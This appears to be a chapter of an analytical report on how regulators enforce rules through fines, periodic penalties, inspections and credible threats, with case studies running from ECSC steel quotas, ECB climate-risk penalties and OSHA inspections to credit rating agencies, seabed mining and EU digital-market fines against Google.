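Under the EU treaties, a Commission decision ordering a company to pay has the same force as a court judgment. The Commission has no bailiffs of its own, so it relies on national ones to seize the company's assets. Before they can act, a national authority checks only that the decision is genuine. A company that appeals usually pays provisionally or provides a bank guarantee, so it gains little by appealing just to delay. The system works well against firms with property in the EU but much less well against those without.

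### Paying for the past and paying by the day

EU banking law sets separate maximums for fines and periodic penalties. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, the ECB can fine a bank up to twice what it gained from the violation, or up to 10 percent of its annual turnover. If the fine is twice the gain g, the chance of discovery is p, and the bank has nothing else to lose, the compliance condition becomes g ≤ 2pg, so the fine deters the bank if p is at least one half. A periodic penalty can reach 5 percent of the bank's average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months, or about 2.5 percent of a year's turnover in total.

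The chance of discovery matters much less for a periodic penalty, because the authority already knows about the fault. The firm only has to compare what it saves by waiting another day with the penalty for that day. If a bank saves €20,000 a day by not hiring analysts, a daily penalty of €15,000 won't persuade it to hire them, however long the penalty runs, but one of €25,000 will. The six-month limit weakens the penalty, because a bank facing a very expensive repair might prefer to pay for six months and then see whether the ECB takes further action.

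The ECB also uses a simpler procedure for periodic penalties than for fines. According to a presentation by Ugena (2025), the bank has a right to be heard and to see the file, but the independent unit that investigates cases for fines is not involved. The ECB classes periodic penalties as enforcement measures and fines as sanctions. Its total of 370 sanctioning proceedings in 2025 includes those of the national authorities but excludes periodic penalties.

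### Voluntary limits on steel production

An authority that can impose fines may choose not to. In the early 1950s, the European Coal and Steel Community required steel companies to publish their prices and sell at them. Its executive, the High Authority, admitted in 1954 that most of them did not. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) recounts that the High Authority responded by allowing prices to differ from the published ones by up to 2.5 percent. French and Italian producers challenged the new rule and the Court of Justice struck it down, so the Community's rules were enforced mainly against the High Authority rather than the steel companies.

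A much harder test came after 1974, when world demand for steel fell just as European companies were opening new mills. Within a year, steel prices in the Community had dropped by 40 percent. Companies could see that the industry was producing too much, but each had a reason to keep its furnaces running. Mills cost much more to build than to operate, so an extra tonne could bring in cash even at a price that didn't cover the cost of building the mill.

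From January 1977, under a plan named after Commissioner Henri Simonet, the Commission first relied on each company's promise to keep its deliveries near a level the Commission suggested every quarter. Simonet's successor, Étienne Davignon, added minimum prices, which were compulsory for some products. The industry's new association, Eurofer, helped share out the tonnage.

As is usual in a cartel, when most companies cut production and prices rose, a company that ignored these limits could sell more steel at the higher price. The Bresciani, independent producers around Brescia in northern Italy, refused to follow the limits, and so did some French and German firms. According to Alter and Steinberg, companies gave secret discounts and "accidentally" delivered more steel than customers had ordered. The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules, but it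 couldn't fine a company for exceeding a voluntary limit on tonnage.

The voluntary system collapsed in 1980. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán (2021), in *Industrial policy and competition policy*, attribute this to another fall in demand and to the refusal of the Bresciani and some German companies, above all Klöckner, to accept their quotas. Most of the large producers then pressed the Commission to make the limits binding. Germany had opposed this for years, but its steel companies in the Ruhr were now in financial trouble. With the member states' agreement, the Commission declared a "manifest crisis" on 31 October 1980, which allowed it to impose quotas backed by fines.

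### Binding quotas and Klöckner's fine

Every quarter the Commission set a production total for each type of steel and gave each company a share. Companies had to report what they produced. At the end of 1982 the Commission also made them declare their deliveries by country, and a year later it required a certificate for each delivery. These additions raised the probability of detection, since a company hiding extra steel now had to falsify more documents.

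The Commission soon began fining companies. A written answer in the British parliament, Hansard (1983), lists how many it had fined for each quarter: two for the last quarter of 1980 (one only for failing to declare its production), then four, seven, nine and one for the four quarters of 1981. The figure for the last quarter was probably the least complete, since a number of proceedings were still open when the minister gave these figures in February 1983, so the drop doesn't show that the fines had worked.

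The answer lists 19 companies, 12 of them Italian, with fines totalling about 45.6 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro). Klöckner was fined 33.4 million, or 73 percent of the total. The next largest fines were 3.9 million for Finsider, Italy's state-owned steel group, and 3.7 million for Estel in the Netherlands. Most of the others were below half a million.

The standard rate was 75 ECU for each tonne over the quota, and the Commission could double it for a company that exceeded its quota repeatedly or by a tenth or more. At the standard rate, Klöckner's fines correspond to about 445,000 tonnes of excess steel, and at the double rate to half as much.

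A fixed fine per tonne lets a company work out whether breaking the rule is profitable. In an invented example, a tonne sells for 300 ECU and costs 200 to produce in a mill that is already running. The company earns 100 on an extra tonne, pays a fine of 75 and keeps 25, so it gains by breaking the rule even if the Commission is certain to find out. At the double rate for repeat offenders it loses 50, which is why that rate mattered most. A company with a modern mill and low running costs was the most likely to find the standard fine worth paying.

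Stainless steel producers set themselves a higher rate. The Commission's quotas never covered their cold-rolled sheet, so in 1986 they agreed on their own quotas in a cartel that the Commission later condemned. Members that delivered too much were to pay 125 ECU a tonne in the first quarter and 250 after that. Each also had to deposit promissory notes or bank guarantees in advance so that the others could collect. The producers evidently thought that 75 ECU and a promise to pay later would not be enough to make members keep to the quotas.

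Klöckner fought the Commission in a series of cases at the Court of Justice, complaining that its quotas were too small to run its modern works at a profit. The Court upheld the quota system in judgments of 1982 and 1983, and ruled that the Commission didn't have to guarantee each company a profitable level of production. That made sense because nearly every company in the industry was losing money, so a system that exempted those in difficulty would have restricted hardly anybody.

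The Commission fined Thyssen 288,825 ECU. Thyssen argued that officials had promised not to punish it. The Court ruled in 1983 that no official can validly promise not to apply the law. The ruling protected other companies from private deals, but it also limited how far a company could rely on informal assurances from its regulator.

### What held the steel quotas together

The quota system lasted until the middle of 1988, much longer than the voluntary limits. The fines probably helped. The voluntary system had failed partly because companies that kept their promises could do nothing about those that never made any. Binding quotas covered every company, and the fines made it more expensive to ignore them. But most of the large producers had asked for the quotas and were willing to produce less as long as their rivals did the same, so the fines only had to restrain a minority.

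The evidence on compliance is also mixed. Alter and Steinberg conclude that companies and governments kept breaking the rules on prices, quotas and subsidies after 1980. They cite the economist Kent Jones, who found that cheating on prices stopped only when raw material costs rose and companies did best by charging about what the rules required anyway. In terms of the compliance condition, this cheating stopped because g fell, and F had little effect. Jones's finding concerns prices, however, and a company could respect the minimum price and still produce more than its quota.

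Subsidies were far larger than the fines. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán report that the Commission cleared 37.8 billion ECU of state aid to steel companies by the end of 1985. This is more than 800 times the fines on the British list, though the list covers a shorter period. Over 60 percent of the aid went to keeping companies in operation. Italy's steel makers received 13.5 billion. A fine of 3.9 million could hardly deter Finsider, since the Italian state owned the company and was covering its losses. *The Applicability of the ECSC-Cartel Prohibition (Article 65) During a "Manifest Crisis"*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how competition between steel companies had turned into competition between subsidies.

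The aid gave the Commission another way to apply pressure. Under a code that the member states approved in 1981, it could authorise aid only for companies that reduced capacity and had a realistic plan to become profitable. Withholding approval could cost a company hundreds of times more than a fine, and the Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had broken a rule. But it had to work through governments, which didn't always cooperate. In January 1983 it was still waiting for answers from France and Italy about aid they had granted in 1981. When several companies couldn't meet the original deadlines, the member states extended them, and in August 1985 the Commission approved another 4.3 billion in aid.

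Fines therefore played a supporting role in the steel case. They made it costlier for outsiders to undermine an arrangement that most of the industry wanted, but did not make loss-making companies shrink, which depended much more on demand, costs and the conditions attached to public money.

### Banks and climate risk

The European Central Bank supervises about 110 large banks directly. In 2020 it published a non-binding guide on how they should manage climate and environmental risks. For example, a flood can destroy the houses that secure a bank's mortgages, and a carbon tax can bankrupt its borrowers. Over the next six years the ECB went from guidance to reviews, then to deadlines, binding orders and finally periodic penalties.

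In 2022 the ECB reviewed the banks' practices. Elderson (2025), vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, reports in *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks* that 25 percent had no practices in place and another 54 percent had only basic ones. He adds that less than a quarter of banks had given the subject any thought in 2019, so the guide may have prompted some work. But after two years of non-binding advice, almost four in five banks still had basic practices or none.

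In November 2022 the ECB gave each bank its own deadlines. By March 2023 the bank had to complete a materiality assessment of which climate risks could seriously affect it. It had to build those risks into its management and strategy by the end of 2023, and into its stress tests and estimates of the capital it needed by the end of 2024. Many banks missed the first deadline. Elderson said some had "failed to deliver on their promises" (Euronews, 2023). Linklaters' *ECB threatens to fine banks that lag behind* notes that at that point no bank under the ECB's supervision fully met its expectations.

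The table follows the first requirement, the materiality assessment, through to the payments.

| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Non-binding guide | 79% of banks had basic practices or none (in climate risk management generally) |
| November 2022 | Letters with a deadline of March 2023 | 28 banks, about a quarter, did too little and received a binding decision |
| From 2023 | Binding decisions, 22 of the 28 with a possible daily penalty | Almost all of the 28 submitted an adequate assessment in time |
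| November 2025 and February 2026 | Payment of accrued penalties | Two banks |

Banks did better at meeting the second deadline, and only nine received binding decisions over it. By the end of 2024, 56 percent of all banks had what the ECB calls leading practices, up from 3 percent in 2022, while 5 percent had none.

These percentages somewhat overstate the banks' progress. A bank counts as having a leading practice even if it applies it to only a small part of its loans, and the ECB judged the practices of 2024 by the standards of 2022. The table's rows also measure different things. The review covered climate risk management in general, whereas the binding decisions required a first basic step.

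Still, the third row is the best evidence that the binding decisions helped. The 28 banks had ignored or misjudged the guide and then done too little by the first deadline, yet the ECB says that nearly all of them complied once they had a binding decision. But the banks got more time, a legal order and, in 22 cases, the prospect of a daily penalty at the same time. The six banks whose decisions contained no daily penalty would make a useful comparison, but the ECB hasn't published separate results for them.

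The first to pay was the Spanish bank ABANCA. The ECB (2025) announced in November 2025 that ABANCA owed €187,650 because its assessment was 65 days late. In February 2026 the ECB (2026) charged the much larger French bank Crédit Agricole €7,551,050 for 75 days. That is about €2,900 a day for ABANCA and €100,700 a day for Crédit Agricole. The ECB considers a bank's daily turnover, how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

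Both payments were small relative to the banks' size. Crédit Agricole S.A. had revenues of about €27 billion in 2024, or €74 million a day. If the ECB counts turnover in roughly the same way, it could have charged more than €3 million a day. The bank's profit that year was about €7 billion, so the whole penalty equalled about nine hours of profit. Swissinfo's *El BCE sanciona fuertemente a un banco francés* reports that the bank called the penalty purely administrative and expected no significant effect on its results. According to Space Daily's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures*, the bank also said that climate risk was immaterial for the group as a whole and that the detail the ECB wanted had taken extensive work.

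If that is right, the bank was late because the work was hard, and a bigger daily penalty might not have made it much faster. The managerial school would expect this. An enforcement theorist could answer that a bank with tens of thousands of employees can finish a risk assessment by a deadline if it assigns enough people.

The timing was also odd for a measure meant to end a breach. Crédit Agricole's penalty covered a period that ended in 2024, but the ECB set the amount only in February 2026, too late to influence whether the bank complied. The ECB could influence compliance through its decision of February 2024, in which it warned that the penalty would start to accrue after 31 May. The later announcement could show other banks with open deadlines that the ECB does collect penalties.

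### Inspections with and without penalties

In the steel and banking cases, the effect of a fine can't be separated from the effects of everything that came with it. Some studies of American regulators come closer to isolating that effect, because the regulators' inspectors visit thousands of workplaces and penalise only some of them.

Haviland and colleagues (2012), in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates*, studied factories in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. They matched inspections by OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, with workers' insurance claims for injuries that kept them off work. Injuries fell by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year for two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. They found no such effect after inspections without a penalty.

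Inspectors penalise factories where they find violations, and a factory that gets no penalty often had little to repair. Part of the difference between penalised and unpenalised factories may therefore come from the faults that inspectors found rather than from the fines, so it does not follow that inspections achieve nothing without a fine. The penalties were small, typically around $1,000 for a serious violation, which is less than many injuries cost an employer. Sums that small are unlikely to change an employer's calculations much, but they may have made managers pay attention or expect a larger penalty at the next visit.

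The effect also varies over time and with firm size. In an earlier study, *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (2005), Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections with penalties cut injuries by 19 percent in 1979 to 1985 and by 11 percent in 1987 to 1991, but by only 1 percent in 1992 to 1998, too little to distinguish from zero. In Pennsylvania, the effect did not appear in factories with more than 250 employees. This seriously limits how far the result applies to big companies, which usually have their own safety departments and may learn less from a visit.

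A randomised comparison avoids the bias that arises when penalised firms differ from others. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly selected for inspection, and found 9.4 percent fewer injuries there than at similar workplaces that were not selected. This is the effect of an inspection whether or not it led to a penalty. The study shows that inspections by a regulator with the power to fine reduce injuries, but not how much that power contributes.

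Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied large American pulp and paper mills, which must report each month how much pollution they discharge into rivers. In the year after a state's regulators fined one mill, the violation rate across that state fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of the fall came from what they call regulator reputation, meaning that other mills saw the regulator was willing to fine and took more care. Non-monetary sanctions, such as formal warning letters, had no detectable effect.

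This is strong evidence against relying on warnings alone, and it suggests that Haviland's estimate, which covers only the inspected factory, leaves out part of the benefit of a penalty. But the two-thirds is a share of a small number, because mills in this industry usually discharge well below their limits. The study also measures what one more letter adds where mills already know the regulator can fine them, so it doesn't show what letters would do under an authority that has never had that power. Warning letters may go to mills with minor faults, where there is less to gain.

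All of these regulators were national or state agencies that dealt with hundreds or thousands of workplaces. They could fine one firm and expect many others to notice.

### Fines as a price

Fines can also backfire. The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, describes an experiment in which six of ten centres introduced a small fine, equal to about $3 a child, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. After a few weeks, late arrivals had about doubled. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks after introducing it, but parents continued to arrive late.

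Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Once there was a fine, they treated the extra time as a cheap service. In the compliance condition, the fine added a few dollars to F but removed a sense of obligation that had mattered more. The guilt did not return when the fine was dropped, so an authority that tries token fines may not be able to undo the damage.

In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) found a similar effect in a business setting. Participants played factory managers whose industry had agreed to run equipment that cleans its smoke. They kept to the agreement less when there was a small chance of a small fine than when there was no fine at all, because they had begun to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. They complied more under a strong sanction than under the weak one. Because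 the participants ran no real factories, the result is better evidence of how managers may think than of what a company will do.

Outside the laboratory, small fines often work. Injuries fell after the American safety penalties, which were also small. Using records from a video rental shop, Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012) found that customers who had just paid a late fee were less likely to be late the next time. Larger fees had more effect, though the effect faded over time. Unlike parents at the day-care centres, customers felt no guilt towards the shop, so the fee had no moral restraint to displace. Fines may therefore do more harm where people comply out of duty than where they already act out of self-interest.

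In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as payment for doing what is permitted and a sanction as payment for doing what is forbidden. A flat charge per unit works like a price even if the law calls it a fine. The steel fine of 75 ECU a tonne was close to a price, and a company with low costs could treat it as a tax on extra production. Doubling the rate for repeat offenders made it more like a sanction, since a company could not keep overproducing for the same charge per tonne. The ECB's daily penalty has no such increase, and a penalty worth nine hours of profit looks more like a fee. Still, Crédit Agricole delivered its assessment after 75 days, although the cap would have let it keep paying for over three more months.

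Critics also argue that fines make firms less open. A company that may have to pay for a mistake has a reason to hide it and to let its lawyers answer the inspector's questions. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai 1994), a study of Australian nursing homes, offers some support for this. Homes improved more between inspections when their managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Inspectors may have trusted the better managers more to begin with, though Braithwaite and Makkai tried to allow for that.

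Fines can also encourage openness, as they have in competition law. Since 1996 the Commission has offered to waive or reduce the fine of a cartel member that reports the cartel, and companies have handed over evidence that inspectors would have struggled to find. The offer is attractive only because the fine is large. It also depends on each company's fear that another will confess first, so it does little to uncover a violation that a company commits alone.

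## When the regulated firms are few and powerful

An authority that oversees only three companies can't fine one as a warning to hundreds of others, and the public may need all three. But the authority can watch each company closely.

### What a small number of firms changes

The OPCW's chemical weapons inspectors visit about 5 percent of the plants on their list each year, but an authority with twenty inspectors and four firms to oversee can keep five inspectors at each firm all year. The American nuclear regulator has long stationed inspectors at reactor sites, so staff can't tidy up before a visit. With inspectors always on site, the chance of discovery, p, can come close to 1 for violations they can recognise. This helps most when the authority can't impose fines.

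A few firms can also watch one another. Each knows the others' products, hires their former staff and loses sales when a rival saves money by skipping a test. They may share the damage from one firm's accident, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member gets a large part of the benefit. That helps firms police a code, but it also helps them unite against the authority. And if one large firm stays out of a voluntary code, the code doesn't cover much of the industry. Meta, for instance, has not signed the EU's AI code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

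Large firms usually know more about their technology than the authority does. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft to the company's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the regulator had failed to oversee the company properly. Even inspectors who are on site every day can miss a fault if they need the firm to explain what they are looking at.

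Powerful firms are also hard to punish. A firm may supply something that the public can't quickly get elsewhere, or it may be able to move to a country with looser rules. A powerful government may treat a measure against the firm as an attack on itself.

### When a threat is believable

A threat deters a firm only if the firm expects the authority to carry it out. The authority has a reason to carry it out only if doing so costs less than giving way. Suppose a firm saves €30 million by breaking a rule, and the cost of giving way is the €50 million of harm the violation does to the public. Banning the firm's services would cost the firm €400 million, but it would also hurt customers and might provoke the firm's home government. The table shows the costs to the authority and the public it serves, in millions of euros.

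| Measure | Lost services | Trade retaliation | Total | Cheaper than giving way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, rivals can replace the service | 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Ban, no rival can replace it | 80 | 0 | 80 | No |
| Ban, rivals can replace it but a government retaliates | 20 | 60 | 80 | No |
| Suspension of one product, retaliation in proportion | 5 | 6 | 11 | Yes |
| Suspension of one product, retaliation as for a ban | 5 | 60 | 65 | No |

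If no rival can replace a firm's services, the firm can ignore the threat of a ban even though a ban would ruin it. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed after they charged it with a crime in 2002, which left four large firms to audit most big companies. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction. KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. Many observers thought the government couldn't risk reducing four firms to three.

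A threat to suspend a single product is more credible than a threat of a ban. If the suspension would cost the firm €40 million, the expected loss outweighs the €30 million gain only when the chance of discovery exceeds 75 percent. If the firm believed the threat of a ban, that threshold would be only 7.5 percent. Small measures therefore depend on close inspection, which is much easier when there are few firms to inspect.

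Smaller measures lose this advantage if the retaliation doesn't shrink with them. A government that objects to any foreign regulation of its companies may react as strongly to a small fine as to a large one, and the authority then faces nearly the same retaliation for much less effect.

Giving way can also encourage other firms to copy the violation. If two others would do so, the cost of giving way rises to €150 million, and even a ban costing €80 million becomes worth carrying out. Lawmakers can make a threat more believable by requiring the authority to act once it has confirmed a fault, although they can repeal that requirement under the same pressure. The authority can reduce the cost of a ban by giving customers time to find another supplier, but the firm then profits from the violation for longer.

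### Credit rating before and after direct supervision

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a company, a government or a bundle of loans will fail to repay its creditors. Three of them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, have about 90% of the EU market. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so an agency that grades strictly may lose the customer.

In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an intergovernmental body of securities regulators, issued a voluntary code for credit rating agencies. It asked them to keep analysts out of discussions about fees and not to link an analyst's pay to revenue from the borrowers that analyst rated. It also asked each agency to publish its own version of the code and explain any departure from IOSCO's. IOSCO had no power to inspect or punish the agencies.

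The European Commission decided in 2006 that it did not need to propose a law. European securities regulators reviewed the large rating agencies and reported in early 2007 that the agencies mostly followed the code. But in 2006, Moody's had given its top grade to about thirty mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

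In 2008, staff of the US securities regulator examined the three agencies and found that they had struggled with the volume of new products and often hadn't documented why they departed from their models. Some people who worked on ratings had also taken part in discussions about fees. The earlier reviews had mostly compared the agencies' written policies with the code, which is much easier than checking how analysts worked. But better compliance would not have prevented all of the bad ratings, because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country.

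IOSCO tightened its code in May 2008, for example by barring analysts from advising on the design of products they rated. The EU passed a binding regulation in 2009 and made the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the agencies' direct supervisor in July 2011. ESMA can demand documents, question staff and inspect offices. If it finds an infringement, it can order the agency to end the infringement, and it can publish a notice, suspend the use of the agency's ratings for regulatory purposes or withdraw its registration. It can also impose fines, and periodic penalties of 3 percent of average daily turnover for up to six months.

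Withdrawing the registration of one of the big three would be very disruptive, because European banks and insurers use their ratings to calculate how much capital they need. ESMA has relied on much milder sanctions against them, including these:

| Year | Agency | Fault | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | S&P | Sent subscribers a mistaken message suggesting a downgrade of France | Public notice |
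| 2016 | Fitch | Shared news of coming government ratings inside its parent group, among other faults | €1.38 million |
| 2017 | Moody's | Did not properly explain its ratings of international bodies | €1.24 million |
| 2019 | Fitch | Conflicts of interest involving a shareholder | €5.1 million |
| 2021 | Moody's | Conflicts of interest involving shareholders | €3.7 million |
| 2023 | S&P | Released ratings too early | €1.11 million |

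The law keeps these fines low. For the most serious infringements, ESMA starts with a base amount of €500,000 to €750,000 and multiplies it for aggravating circumstances, for example by 1.5 if the infringement lasted more than six months. Moody's 2021 fine equalled about six hours of its worldwide revenue. By contrast, S&P paid American authorities $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings before the financial crisis.

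The evidence on whether conduct improved is mixed. ESMA has found faults that IOSCO had no means of finding, such as agencies rating companies connected to their own shareholders, and the agencies had to correct them. Each of the big three appears twice in the table, but this doesn't prove that sanctions failed. Fitch's 2019 fine, for instance, largely concerned conduct that predated its 2016 fine. The EU's Court of Auditors concluded in 2015 that ESMA's supervision was "well established but not yet fully effective".

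Cleaner procedures have not clearly produced better ratings. *Regulating rating agencies* (Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the big three agencies became more conservative about European banks after the EU's reforms and gave more false warnings. An agency that fears its supervisor may find it safer to rate too low than too high. Investors gain little if ratings go from too high to too low, although ratings that are too low are probably less dangerous.

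Making the market less concentrated might not help either. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the years in which Fitch grew into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. Where Fitch gained market share, the other two gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. A borrower can more easily threaten to leave an agency when it has three to choose from instead of two.

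### Seabed mining and the American alternative

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its members are states, but it signs contracts directly with companies, each of which needs a state sponsor. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), a commission of 41 experts supervises the contractors and advises the 36-state governing Council. In July 2026 the commission's chair said that most contractors carried out their work plans satisfactorily, but that some had answered questions about their obligations inadequately or not at all.

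The Authority has stronger powers than many of the bodies described so far. Under Annex III of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that has explored an area gets priority when it applies to mine there, but the Authority can withdraw this priority if the company's performance is unsatisfactory. It can also fine a company, or suspend or terminate its contract. But it can suspend or terminate a contract only if the company has committed serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or has defied a final court ruling. Except in an environmental emergency, the company must have a chance to go to court before any of these penalties takes effect.

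These powers deter a company less if it can mine under another country's law. The United States never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for international waters, and the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one within days. Two other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), already held exploration contracts with the Authority. The area in the American application partly overlaps with theirs, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). In January 2026 the company enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

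The Council opened an inquiry into possible non-compliance in July 2025 (RNZ, 2025). The contractors had promised to act within the international system, and the question was whether their parent company's American plans broke that promise. If so, they could lose their exploration rights, according to Energy Daily.

In June 2026 NORI and TOML took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), the companies complained that the commission had singled them out without notice and never explained why. On 18 July the tribunal's seabed chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and answer their questions about the inquiry, but refused to suspend the inquiry. The judges noted that the Authority had not answered requests for clarification.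 A clearer letter at the start might have taken away the companies' best argument.

Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract by another five years. It followed a recommendation from the commission and told officials to have the company's work programme adjusted first (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that many Council members regarded the extension and the inquiry as separate procedures. Greenpeace points out that the chamber had not ordered an extension, and a representative of the group calls the extension a "dangerous precedent" in Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

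The extension was probably the safer choice legally. A 1994 agreement requires the Authority to extend the contract of a company that has tried in good faith to meet its obligations, and an unfinished inquiry was a weak reason to refuse. But the extension let the parent company keep its international rights while it pursued American rights to some of the same seabed. Refusal would have been much milder than termination, because the contract was about to expire anyway. The Authority won't have another chance to refuse an extension for five years.

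The Authority would also have lost something by refusing, because without a contract NORI would have owed it no reports and had less reason to answer its questions. The company evidently still valued the contracts, since it went to court over them. International rights may reassure lenders, buyers and partners in countries that belong to the Authority. According to Greenpeace, the Swiss-Dutch company Allseas has agreed to supply the technology for mining under the American permit. Switzerland and the Netherlands are members, so their governments could put pressure on Allseas even if the Authority couldn't stop Allseas's customer.

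In November 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the American application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) reports that certification would not yet allow mining, because NOAA would still have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments. Conservation groups had already sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the company. They complained that the agency had released none of the relevant documents, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

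The Authority's Council was not due to meet again until March 2027, and its rules for commercial mining were still unfinished after negotiations that began in 2014. The inquiry matters beyond one firm because other companies have applied for American exploration licences. If a contractor can seek a permit elsewhere and keep its place in the international system, others have little reason not to do the same.

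### American pressure on EU digital enforcement

The European Commission has far more leverage than the Seabed Authority, because a technology company that leaves the EU gives up one of its largest markets. The companies also have the backing of a government that can retaliate against the EU's exports.

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the conduct of dominant online platforms. Of this, €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million was for restricting how app developers sell to customers, according to *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals* (Ziady, 2026). Google had begun testing and introducing some changes before the decision. It had 60 days to carry out the Commission's corrective measures or risk periodic penalties.

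President Trump responded the next day. AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine* reports that he promised a trade investigation under Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. He predicted that the EU would reverse the penalties entirely. Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, and that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others.

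The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would be roughly €5 billion a year, several times the fine. American buyers would pay part of that. The Commission presumably thought that giving way would do damage beyond this case, because every other large platform would have learned that complaining to Washington works.

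The Commission has continued to issue fines despite pressure. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the same law in April 2025, during tariff talks. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case over online advertising, after the EU's trade commissioner reportedly delayed the announcement by a few days. Trump threatened tariffs then too. Canada, by contrast, abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

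Pressure may still have affected the timing. The Commission opened its cases against Apple, Meta and Google on the same day in March 2024, and the law sets a target of twelve months. It decided the Apple and Meta cases after thirteen months, but took twenty-eight to decide Google's. Trade negotiations may explain some of the delay, but the Commission was also discussing changes with Google, and a regulator that would rather fix violations than punish them would allow time for such talks.

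It's also hard to tell whether the threats made the fines smaller. Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* ranks the €890 million among the smallest EU fines on Google. It equals about one day of revenue for Google's parent company, while the law allows up to 10 percent of annual turnover. Keating's *EU issues rash of competition fines against US tech giants* quotes the German politician Alexandra Geese, who compared it to a fine for fare-dodging that costs less than the ticket. But the Commission issued its first fines under this law after Trump returned to office, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. The other Google fines in Mint's list came under competition law, where fines are calculated differently.

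The available evidence therefore suggests that enforcement against these firms is harder and perhaps slower, but that the Commission has not given it up. Some of the burden falls on individuals. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission had fined the social network X €120 million, the American government barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners from entering the country. American support may also weaken the effect of a fine, because a company that expects its government to get the penalty reversed has a reason to put off expensive changes.

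### Regulatory capture

An authority may also come to serve the industry it oversees without any open threat, which is harder to see. Scholars call this regulatory capture, and the economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few firms gain a great deal from lenient rules and organise to get them, while millions of people each lose a little and hardly notice. Officials don't have to be corrupt for this to happen. They may simply spend every working day with a firm's engineers, rely on its data and hope to work there later. That hope is a stronger temptation in a concentrated industry, where an expert has few other employers to choose from.

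Rating agencies show how such hopes can affect judgment. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who left to work for companies they had rated had previously given those companies more favourable ratings than other agencies did. But job prospects can also make officials stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued tougher cases than colleagues who stayed, probably to show future employers how good they were. A ban on such moves could therefore deprive an authority of some of its most energetic staff, so a waiting period before officials can join a company they supervised may be a better compromise.

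Rotation limits how close inspectors get to a firm. The American nuclear regulator has moved its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. The EU similarly requires rating agencies to rotate their lead analysts, who can cover the same borrower for no more than four years. But a newcomer knows less and has to ask the firm for more explanations. Keeping one experienced inspector on each team while the others change reduces this problem.

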